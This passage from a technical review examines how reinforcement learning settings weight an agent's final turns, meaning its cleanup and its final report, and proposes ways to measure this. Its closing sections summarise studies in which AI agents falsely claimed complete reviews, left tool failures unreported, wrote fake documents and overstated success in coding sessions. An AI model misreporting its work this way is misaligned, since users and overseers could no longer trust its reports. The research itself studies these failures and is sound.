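Their method therefore applies the decay once per turn and then adjusts individual tokens around the turn's average. In one training run of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance in the critic's predictions within an episode. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B scored 40.9% with PPO, 41.8% with per-turn decay but no token adjustment, and 48.1% with the full method. Each score comes from a single training run, so the 0.9-point gain from per-turn decay alone could easily be chance. The episodes had at most 20 turns. With a $\lambda$ of 0.8, credit reaches back about five turns, which is a small part of a long repair.

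Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, use traces without a critic. At each token, their update applies the episode's advantage to that token and, with weights $\lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$, to the tokens before it. They call this style "recent", but adding up everything a token receives shows that it favours early tokens. A token with $n$ tokens left, including itself, gets a total weight of

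$$1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, a token far from the end gets a weight of 100 and the last token gets 1. The average over a 300-token report is 69. Another variant multiplies each token's loss by the trace that has built up so far, so the weight starts at 1 and approaches 100 after a few hundred tokens, and the report gets full weight. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that all their variants beat GRPO on mathematics problems. Since the variants favor opposite ends of an episode, we can't tell from these gains which end needs more weight.

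### Episodes without an ending

An agent that reaches its limit on turns or tokens stops before it can clean up or report. If the trainer scores such an episode as a failure, every token in it gets a negative multiplier, which encourages the agent to finish sooner. If the trainer drops the episode, the agent gets no penalty for repeating steps without making progress. Either way, the episode contains no cleanup or report to train on. If a fifth of episodes hit the limit, all the endings come from the other four fifths, which are probably the easier tasks. The agent then gets the least practice at reporting on harder tasks, which need more explanation.

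Dropping truncated answers can still improve performance. In *DAPO*, it raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36. Later adding a penalty that increases as an answer approaches the length limit raised the score from 38 to 41.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this penalty to count turns instead of tokens. They trained a 72-billion-parameter coding agent, whose success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 39%. Once an episode reaches $L_{\text{thr}}$ turns, under a limit of $T_{\max}$, the trainer adds

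$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_{\text{thr}} - |\tau|}{T_{\max} - L_{\text{thr}}}$$

to the test result, where $|\tau|$ is the number of turns.

With a threshold of 30 turns and a limit of 50, each extra turn would lower the reward by 0.05, so two turns of cleanup in the 40-turn repair would lower it by 0.10. If the agent cleans up half the time, the expected push on the log-odds of cleanup is $0.25 \times (-0.10) = -0.025$, about a sixth as strong as the push of 0.15 on the diagnosis. The relative effect is larger in groups where every attempt passes the tests. If half the attempts in such a group clean up, dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference of 0.10 into multipliers of $-1$ for those attempts and $+1$ for the rest. Golubev and colleagues did not measure cleanup. Their agent ends an episode with a submit command that takes no arguments, so it has no final report to train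 either.

Some systems stop episodes even earlier to save computation. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) stops groups whose attempts will probably all earn the same reward and therefore contribute no gradient. It runs eight attempts at each household task in ALFWorld, with at most 30 steps per attempt. After step 10, it measures how much the action sequences differ and stops the whole group if they are too similar.

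This rule stopped 21 of 100 groups. In 17 of those 21, all eight attempts would have earned the same reward. The full set of groups kept 96.7% of its total advantage, measured as a vector length. In training runs with four random seeds, the rule cut training time by 10.7%, and the average success rate on unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points.

The rule does little harm when the reward covers only the task. But eight attempts that start with the same ten actions could still end with different reports, and a reward that graded the reports would distinguish them. The rule stopped 10 of the 25 groups in which every attempt failed, and those groups give an agent that writes reports the most opportunities to learn to admit failure.

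Logs may not show how many episodes are missing an ending. The truncation statistic that Liufu and colleagues log counts attempts that reach the token budget but not those that reach the limit of 100 interactions. It also doesn't separate the reasons for stopping. Directly counting the episodes that have a final message would be more useful.

### Old policies and clipped tokens

PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent wrote it. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further gradient once its ratio is above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its ratio is below 0.8.

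*DAPO* points out that clipping holds back rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 90% has no effective upper limit. This matters for rare behaviour at the end of an episode, such as opening the final report with an admission of failure. If an agent does this 1% of the time, and each batch raises that probability by at most a fifth, reaching 50% takes at least 22 batches. With the higher limit of 1.28 that *DAPO* recommends, it takes at least 16. But clipping isn't a hard limit, because updates to other tokens can change the same probability. It also has no effect if the trainer makes only one update on each fresh batch.

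Long episodes are often partly out of date by the time the trainer uses them. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an asynchronous set-up in which the model keeps generating while the trainer replaces its weights, so a single episode can contain text from several versions. If an episode takes 35 minutes and the weights change every 10, the first file search comes from a model about three updates older than the one that writes the report. The early tokens' ratios have had more time to move away from 1, so clipping is more likely to remove those tokens.

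Late tokens have a different problem. The trainer would have to multiply together the ratios of all the tokens before a late token to correct it fully, because those tokens determined the situation in which the agent wrote it. Li and colleagues show that clipping each token separately doesn't provide this correction. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. Almost no individual token would be near the clipping limits, but the product of the ratios would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 tokens and nearly 4 after 17,800.

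Using the full product makes the update noisy because a few episodes can dominate it. Huang and colleagues measure this with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of episode $i$. If one of eight episodes has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 3.2. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a lag of ten updates, the effective sample size collapsed, and then the reward fell sharply. Their method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low and uses a baseline that accounts for the weights. In a test with tool use over several turns, it matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

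Another option is to clip a whole sequence at once, using the average of its tokens' log-ratios. The update then includes both the first file search and the final report, or neither. Wang and colleagues found that this kept agent training stable, while looser clipping of individual tokens led to collapse. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that sequence-level clipping removes far more tokens and lets successful samples dominate the update. When the training code also divides by length, this makes responses shorter and shorter.

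### Text scored in a different context

An agent's history is often too long for its context window, so the system shortens or summarises it. If the trainer then calculates token probabilities from the full history, it scores the text using context that the agent didn't have when it wrote it. Li and colleagues show that this biases the gradient, and that the problem gets worse in later turns as the system omits more of the history, so the final report is the most affected.

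The bias can work against accurate reports. Suppose a summary leaves out a failed test run, and the agent, writing from the summary, is equally likely to report the failure or to write that all tests passed. Given the full history, the model would report the failure with a probability of 0.9. Even before the first update, the ratio is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for the true statement and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for the false one. With clipping between 0.8 and 1.2, the multipliers are:

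| Statement in the report | Ratio | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| False | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Training can only shift probability from the true statement to the false one. If successes and failures are equally common, the expected push on the log-odds of the true statement is $-0.09$, even though no grader reads the report. This push acts on the model's behaviour when the full history is in its context, and may carry over only partly to reports it writes from summaries.

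Some trainers recalculate the old probabilities from the full history as well. The ratios then start at 1, but the pushes still don't cancel in each situation, because the agent didn't sample its text from the probabilities the trainer uses. RTPO avoids both problems because it trains on the same shortened history the agent saw.

Even a trainer that uses the right context can leave the agent without the evidence it needs. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains search agents with a context that limits how much raw tool output accumulates but keeps all of the agent's reasoning. Such an agent might finish with its earlier interpretation of a result in context, but not the result itself. The system also resets the search if it gets too long before the agent answers. For a coding agent, a reset could remove the record of changes that are still in the repository, and the agent needs that record for both the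 cleanup and the report.

### Unlikely tokens after tool output

Tool output can put the model in situations it rarely met in earlier training, where the text it writes may have had a very low probability. In Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Aditya Challapally tracked how far token probabilities moved during training, separately for text before and after tool output. The 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio grew steadily during training for tokens after tool output, but stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts. The average loss, reward and entropy showed no corresponding change. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

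A few tokens can have this effect without changing the averages much. If 1% of tokens have a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the average ratio is only 1.09, but the average squared ratio, which drives the variance of the update, nearly doubles to 1.99. Clipping limits large ratios only when the advantage is positive, so in a failed episode a token with a ratio of 10 gets a multiplier of $-10$. Unlikely tokens also have longer score vectors, so the Optimal Token Baseline gives them more weight.

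Challapally's experiments were small, and he presents the evidence as qualitative. The experiments also don't distinguish the end of an episode from its middle, since almost every turn after the first follows some tool output. The final report could be affected more than other turns if it follows a surprising test result, but so could any turn in which the agent reacts to an error.

### A checklist for endings

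The table compares each setting with a trainer that gives every token equal weight. "Measured" means an experiment tested the effect, though usually not on final reports or cleanup. "Derived" means the effect follows from the formula or from the calculations above. The effects of different settings can add up. For example, a trainer that averages per episode, drops truncated episodes and penalizes extra turns gives endings too little weight in long episodes and discourages cleanup.

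| Setting in the training code | Effect on endings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, or constant divisor | Equal weight per token | Derived |
| Average per episode | Underweighted in long episodes; shorter reports after success, longer after failure | Longer wrong answers measured in mathematics; rest derived |
| Average per turn | Short reports overweighted; stronger push on report length | Derived |
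| Discount per turn | Overweighted, but the agent learns to finish sooner | Derived |
| GAE with $\lambda$ below 1 per token | Last tokens overweighted if the critic is poor; possible push towards overclaiming | Derived |
| GRPO-λ, "recent" traces | Last few hundred tokens underweighted | Derived |
| GRPO-λ, direct token weights | Full weight; first few hundred tokens of the episode underweighted | Derived |
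| Penalty for extra turns | Push against cleanup | Derived |
| Truncated episodes dropped or scored as failures | Missing from the longest episodes | Derived; benefit of dropping measured in mathematics |
| Similar groups stopped early | Missing, including from many groups where every attempt fails | Measured in ALFWorld; effect on graded reports derived |
| Weights replaced during an episode | Overweighted if clipping removes older tokens, but with larger uncorrected errors | Instability measured; direction derived |
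| Summaries in the agent's context, full history in training | Wrongly weighted; possible push against accurate statements | Derived |
| Unrestricted tool output | Occasional very large updates, as in any turn after a tool call | Measured qualitatively, not for endings separately |

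## Measuring where training has changed a model

Most of the effects in the checklist follow from formulas that leave out side effects, such as training at one turn changing behaviour at another. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would also detect these side effects. The most detailed comparisons so far use mathematics problems, where an episode is a single answer. Measurements on coding agents are newer and less detailed.

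### Next-token probabilities before and after training

For *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had a trained model answer competition problems and then went through each answer token by token. At every position they gave the original model the same preceding text and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

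$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{M(v)} .$$

The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no possible token in common. If training shifts a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 90:10, the divergence is about 0.10, which is the team's threshold for a large change.

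The original model was Qwen2.5-32B. One trained version used DAPO, and the other used SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. On AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Training the same model to imitate written solutions instead changed it at many more positions. Reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens to which the original model already gave high probability. Even where the change was large, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time.

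The average change was largest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose a little towards the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual answers varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout. A mathematical answer ends with the part that the grader checks, so we expect training to change its last tokens. The late rise is therefore weak evidence about how training changes a final report that no grader reads.

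Small divergences can also matter for reports. Suppose the first word of a report determines whether the agent claims success after a failed repair. If the rate of such claims drifts from 60% to 48%, the divergence at that word is only 0.007. The team's main analysis could miss even bigger shifts because, like the sampler, it keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If the rate rose from 75% to 99%, only that one word would be kept for either model, and the divergence would be zero. The team got similar overall results with full distributions, but a study of final reports should use them from the start.

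How widespread the change looks depends on the measure. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, counted the tokens whose log-probability had moved by at least 0.3, meaning their probability had risen by at least 35% or fallen by at least 26%. By the end of training, 52.7% of tokens had moved this much in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model and the training method also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

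### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out whether the changed tokens matter, the Qwen team let one model write and the other intervene. In the forward version, the original model writes the answer. Wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold, the trained model picks the next token, and then the original model continues. The reverse version puts the original model's choices into the trained model's answers. On AIME 2024 the results were:

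| Training method | Whose tokens replace whose | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained into original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original into trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained into original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Original into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

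The counts exclude swaps where both models picked the same token. On AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 5.3% to above 14%, slightly more than the 12.7% that the SimpleRL model reached by itself.

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy therefore depends on a small share of the tokens, much as the outcome of the 40-turn repair depends on two turns. But the team always started swapping from the beginning of the answer, and accuracy changed gradually as they allowed more swaps. They never swapped only the late tokens, so we can't tell how much the late rise in divergence contributes. Accuracy also depends only on the final answer, so this test would count a token as unimportant if it only made the explanation less honest.

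The team also tried giving some tokens more weight during training. Extra weight on tokens that were already changing quickly raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%. Extra weight on tokens that were changing slowly raised it to 44.9%, so we can't tell from this experiment which tokens need more training.

### Large gradients and consistent gradients

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each token contributes to the gradient. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about half of the total gradient norm, and the top 10% for about 70%. The norm measures the size of each token's contribution but not whether contributions from different episodes point in the same direction, so these figures alone don't show where the model learns.

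In the repair example, with multipliers of $+1$ and $-1$, every push on the diagnosis has a size of 0.5, and the pushes average 0.3 towards the right diagnosis. After a failed repair, each push on the report has a size of 0.4 or 0.6, but the pushes average zero. Judged by the norm alone, the report would seem almost as well trained as the diagnosis.

*RAGEN-2* found a similar mismatch in real training. It sorted prompts into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradient from each group. The gradient norm rose with the variance, but it was still substantial when the variance was close to zero and there was almost nothing to learn. This may be partly because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in reward. The terms that keep the model close to its starting point and preserve its randomness contributed about the same gradient in every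 group, so they should be logged separately.

Late turns are especially easy to misread in this way. *SimpleTIR* (2025), which trains models to reason with tools over several turns, found that improbable tokens were more common in later turns. Such tokens have long score vectors, so a large gradient late in an episode may only reflect the low probability of the tokens sampled there.

To test for a consistent direction, we can split the episodes into two halves, average the gradient in each, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the averages. The cosine rises with more episodes if there is a signal and stays near zero otherwise. We can also use the signal-to-noise ratio, as Pernot and Retault do. Pure noise gives a measured ratio of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ gradients, so only a higher value is evidence of a signal. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) calculates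 a squared version of the ratio from eight responses per prompt, for which pure noise would give about 0.125.

Small samples can hide a real signal. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) applied both tests to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With 256 attempts, the model's gradient looked like noise, and a signal emerged only as the number of attempts grew. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated the similarity between gradients twice, using different random samples each time. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

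Measuring at one checkpoint isn't enough either. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compared the gradients from several groups of tokens with the full update. The gradient from one group, called anchors in the paper, agreed strongly with the full update early in training, but this agreement gradually disappeared.

### How the point of failure moves

*R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model itself look for the turn where an attempt went wrong. Four of the eight attempts in each group are ordinary. After each of these, the model reads the transcript with the environment's feedback, names a *pivot* turn and writes advice. If it judges the attempt a failure or inefficient, it tries again from the pivot with that advice. The trainer then removes the advice from the text, so that the model learns to act without it, and leaves the turns before the pivot out of the update. It also triples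 the positive advantages.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average reward of 0.93 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.72 for GRPO. Leaving out the turns before the pivot contributed little to this gain, since the reward was still 0.91 when the trainer included them.

During training, this pivot moved to later turns in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but only briefly in WebShop. Its position depends on the model's own diagnoses of where an attempt went wrong, so some of the movement may come from better diagnosis. In ScienceWorld, where subtask rewards can be used to locate the actual error, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's diagnosis was within one turn of the right place 36% of the time after 100 training steps and 61% after 400. The average pivot position also covers only attempts the model selected for improvement, and late in training those may come from longer or harder tasks.

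A pivot also isn't necessarily the turn where the chance of success fell. In one ALFWorld attempt, the agent spent 25 steps looking for a keychain and never checked the armchair it was on. All its actions were valid, so the model attributed the failure to the overall search strategy and restarted from the beginning.

Still, we would expect a later pivot from the division of variance. In the repair, the diagnosis accounts for 36% of the variance of the reward when the agent gets it right half the time. When the agent gets it right 99% of the time, the diagnosis accounts for about 2% and the fix for the other 98%. As the agent masters early turns, the learning signal therefore shifts to later turns that can still change the reward, but not to the cleanup or the report. If the fix also works 99% of the time after a right diagnosis, about 87% of groups of eight will contain only successes and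 provide no gradient.

By the time the agent is good at the task, failures have fallen from half of all attempts to about 2%, so the agent has very few chances to practise admitting failure, even if the reward covers its report. A developer who waits until then to reward honest reports of failure would have to find harder tasks to train on.

### Measurements on coding agents

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, come closest to measuring change turn by turn. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared it with the original model. At each intermediate state, they drew 16 actions from the trained model and 16 from the original. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task, they scored each action by how many unit tests its code passed. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they calculated the exact value of each move under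 optimal play.

| States compared | Trained model's actions better, DeepCoder-MT | Trained model's actions better, FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |

The trained model started each episode behind the original and overtook it in later turns. After an inserted error, it solved 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. When fewer turns were allowed, the trained model's overall lead shrank and sometimes reversed.

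In these tasks, the gains from training appeared in the late turns, so late turns are not generally undertrained. The scores for single actions are harder to interpret. The programming agent's reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33, but its average score per action fell by 0.10. A step that runs a quick experiment would pass few unit tests even if it led to the right solution later, so the agent may have learned to investigate first. The states in late turns are also a biased sample, because the agent has already finished the easier tasks by then.

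Other papers counted behaviours in transcripts from early and late in training. *CodeMidas* (2026) and *LEGO-RL* (2026) did this for agents that edit software repositories, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) did it for an agent that writes programs with machine-checked proofs. The last row of the table is from that last paper's code-generation run on the benchmark DafnyBench.

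| Source | Behaviour | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeMidas* | Searches and file reads before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| *CodeMidas* | Different checks after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| *LEGO-RL* | Reads back a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| *LEGO-RL* | Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| *LEGO-RL* | Ends with an explicit finish | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL* | Submits again after a failed first submission | 87.6% | 99.4% |

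Several of these behaviours come late in an episode, and the ones that changed most can affect the reward. Reading back an edit or running the tests may reveal a mistake in time to fix it, and a second submission may pass. The explicit finish, which is closest to a final report, changed least among the *LEGO-RL* behaviours in the table. With 420 attempts each at the start and end of training, the 95% interval for that change runs from about $-0.4$ to $+7.6$ percentage points, so the change may be due to chance.

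Training also changes episode length, so turn numbers are a poor basis for comparison. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98. Turn 90 would be near the middle of a typical attempt before training and near the end afterwards. It is better to compare the same kind of event, such as the first edit or the last message, and it helps to use the same tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared the original and trained models on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The trained model solved 18 tasks that the original had failed and failed one that the original had solved.

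Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much action values vary, or how consistent gradients are, in the final turns of a coding or research agent's episode. The token-level studies cover mathematics and science questions, the pivot data come mainly from short simulated tasks, and the counts from coding agents don't show whether the last message was true.

### A protocol for measuring late turns

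Combining these methods can give a test of the closing turns. A worked example uses the agent from the 40-turn repair and 50 tasks it sometimes solves.

To find the turns that can affect the reward, researchers can run the agent once on each task and save the repository, the running processes and the message history before five turns: the first file search, the diagnosis, the fix, the first cleanup command and the final report. The rules for choosing these turns should not depend on what happens later. Choosing the state before the last edit, for example, favours states from which the agent happened to stop editing. Including turns that look unimportant also helps. For this reason, *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which tests when to steer an agent, measures the effect of steering at every step rather than only at steps that some trigger selects.

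From each saved state, sample $K = 8$ actions and run $M = 8$ continuations after each one. Score them with the full training reward, including any penalties for length or format. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why one continuation per action isn't enough: redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it. For rewards of 0 or 1, let $\bar{R}_a$ be the average reward after action $a$ and $\bar{R}$ the average over all the actions. The estimated variance of the action values is then

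$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_a (\bar{R}_a - \bar{R})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_a \frac{\bar{R}_a (1-\bar{R}_a)}{M-1} .$$

The second term removes the spread caused by chance later in the episode. If all actions are equally good and half of the continuations succeed, the estimate for one state is typically off by about 0.018, and the average over 50 states by about 0.0025. The true values in the repair are 0.09 for the diagnosis, 0.16 for the fix and zero for the other three turns.

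Measuring all five points takes about 322,000 turns, the equivalent of 8,050 full attempts. The first three points account for 98% of that because their continuations are long. Measuring only the cleanup and the report takes 7,200 turns, or 180 full attempts.

One method is to log the gradient separately for each kind of turn. Full gradients would take a lot of storage, so *CAST* (2026) takes only the gradient of the model's output layer and compresses it with a fixed random projection. It estimates the average direction from 32 of its 48 attempts and checks it against the other 16. With GRPO, attempts at the same task share a baseline, so their gradients are not independent and should all go on the same side of the split.

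Another useful number to log is how far each update pushes the model towards claiming success in its final report after a failure. To measure this, one can calculate the gradient of the log-odds of a false claim on a fixed set of saved end states, then project each episode's gradient onto that direction. Estimating the gradient along one direction takes far fewer episodes than estimating all of it.

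**An evaluator can compare the model's reports and cleanup before and after training.** For the reports, both versions of the model write from the same saved end states of failed repairs, half of them from each version's attempts, and the evaluator counts the false claims. For cleanup, both versions continue from the same finished repairs, and a program lists the files and processes they leave behind.

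Token probabilities can show changes that the counts miss. For each report the trained model writes, the differences between the two models' log-probabilities can be summed over all its tokens. The average of this sum across reports is the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole reports. Zhu and colleagues calculated the same sum for entire successful episodes on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and got about 228 for the trained model's episodes. Splitting that total by turn would show how much of the change falls on the ending. A per-token average is less useful because it can hide a change in one decisive word. If that word has a divergence of 0.10 and the report's other 299 tokens haven't changed, the average is only 0.0003. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared token distributions on 30 hard mathematics problems, which provide thousands of tokens, but 30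 reports would provide only 30 examples of a choice that occurs once per report.

The sample size needed depends on the effect. In the first three rows below, the sample is large enough to make the effect about twice its standard error. In the other rows, it gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, if the attempts are independent.

| Effect to detect | Sample |
|---|---|
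| Average variance of action values of 0.005 | 50 states with 64 continuations each |
| Push towards honesty when admitting failure earns 0.2 | About 75 failed attempts |
| Push towards longer reports after failures, from averaging the loss per episode | About 7,000 failed attempts |
| False claims after failures falling from 60% to 48% | 270 reports from each model |
| False claims after failures falling from 99% to 98% | 2,300 reports from each model |
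| Explicit finishes rising from 88.3% to 91.9% | 1,080 attempts from each model |

The rate of false claims may have drifted at random in a single training run, and a larger sample of reports wouldn't rule that out. Repeating the comparison on three or four training runs with different random seeds would show whether the rate tends to move in the same direction.

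## Checking how accurate final reports are and whether agents clean up

Researchers who test a released agent usually can't compare it with the model from before reinforcement learning, but they can measure how often its final report contradicts the record of what it did. They can't tell from a high error rate alone whether training was insufficient or misdirected, but any explanation has to fit the errors that agents make.

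### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which an agent reviews a set of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. In its five scenarios, the agent plans a software team's next sprint from its backlog, checks a collection of mathematical proofs, or reviews a code repository for security, infrastructure or release problems. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review, and nothing stops it from opening every file.

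The agent's tool calls show which files it opened. The agent can also start subagents, which are extra copies of a model that share the work. A file counts as covered if the agent or a subagent received at least one line from it that appears nowhere else. A language model then compares the brief and the final message with the list of files the agent missed. If the review was incomplete, the agent may have admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading.

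Across 1,140 runs of twelve models, 774 reviews (67.9%) were incomplete. Of those, 409 falsely claimed full coverage and 213 didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of those: false claim | Gap left out | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
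| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed to have read everything, but it usually didn't mention that it hadn't. Claude Opus 5 always described how much it had read, but these descriptions were false more often than true.

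Each scenario contains one to four planted defects, and agents missed more of them when they skipped files. When agents falsely claimed full coverage, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. When they admitted a gap, they missed 76.8%, but they had warned the user. These figures pool easy and hard scenarios, so skipped files may not explain the whole difference. Still, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

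The 80.4% is not an estimate for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and spread the evidence for each defect across several files, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce false claims. But their test for coverage is lenient. In 17.8% of the reviews where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. The benchmark doesn't count any of these reviews as misleading, whatever the agent claimed about its thoroughness.

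### Failures the agent has seen

An agent that skips a file can report the omission only if it notices it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested failures that are harder to overlook. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks that the agent couldn't complete as requested, for example because the file-reading tool returned an error or the document to download didn't exist. An agent that guessed or made something up still counted as honest if it said so.

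When the reading tool was broken, the agents failed to mention the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the document didn't exist, in 45.0% of cases they wrote a fake version and saved it. Only GPT-5 always reported that it couldn't get the document.

The answer format accounts for part of this. Some tasks required a strict format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which leaves little room for an explanation. In a test with three models, the average rate of unreported failures was 90.0% with a strict format and 57.5% without one. Adding a tool for reporting failures cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. So in many of these cases the agent had probably recognised the failure and could report it, but didn't do so in an ordinary answer.

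### Reports in real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to log in public repositories. They sampled 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where possible, and checked the resulting 435 reports against the preceding transcripts. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, but not merely because a test was missing.

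To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported actions, quantities or check results | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Real work or results credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% |

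The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In a typical case of overstated success, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. In another case, an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

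In both cases the agent did real work but misstated what the work had achieved. Claims that misstated which actions the agent took, or when, made up only 3.8% of the set. However, users notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenges. Users took an average of 4.3 further turns to sort out the challenged claims.

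Another analysis covered 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat, and found severe overselling in only about 2%. Since both analyses draw on SWE-chat, most of the roughly twentyfold difference probably comes from what they counted. Overselling counted as severe only if the false impression was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code running in production. A claim that the agent had some reason to believe wasn't considered flagrant. For example, one agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page. The judge counted this as overselling, but not as severe.

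Yang and colleagues, by contrast, counted a report as unfaithful if even one of its claims was. The reports they used to evaluate FaithDetector, their automatic checker, had nearly six checkable claims each, and from their counts, at least about one claim in eight was unfaithful. A per-report rate will therefore be much higher than a per-claim rate, and it rises with the length of the report. A per-session rate should be higher still, because a session can contain several reports, so the 2% figure is low even though it counts whole sessions.

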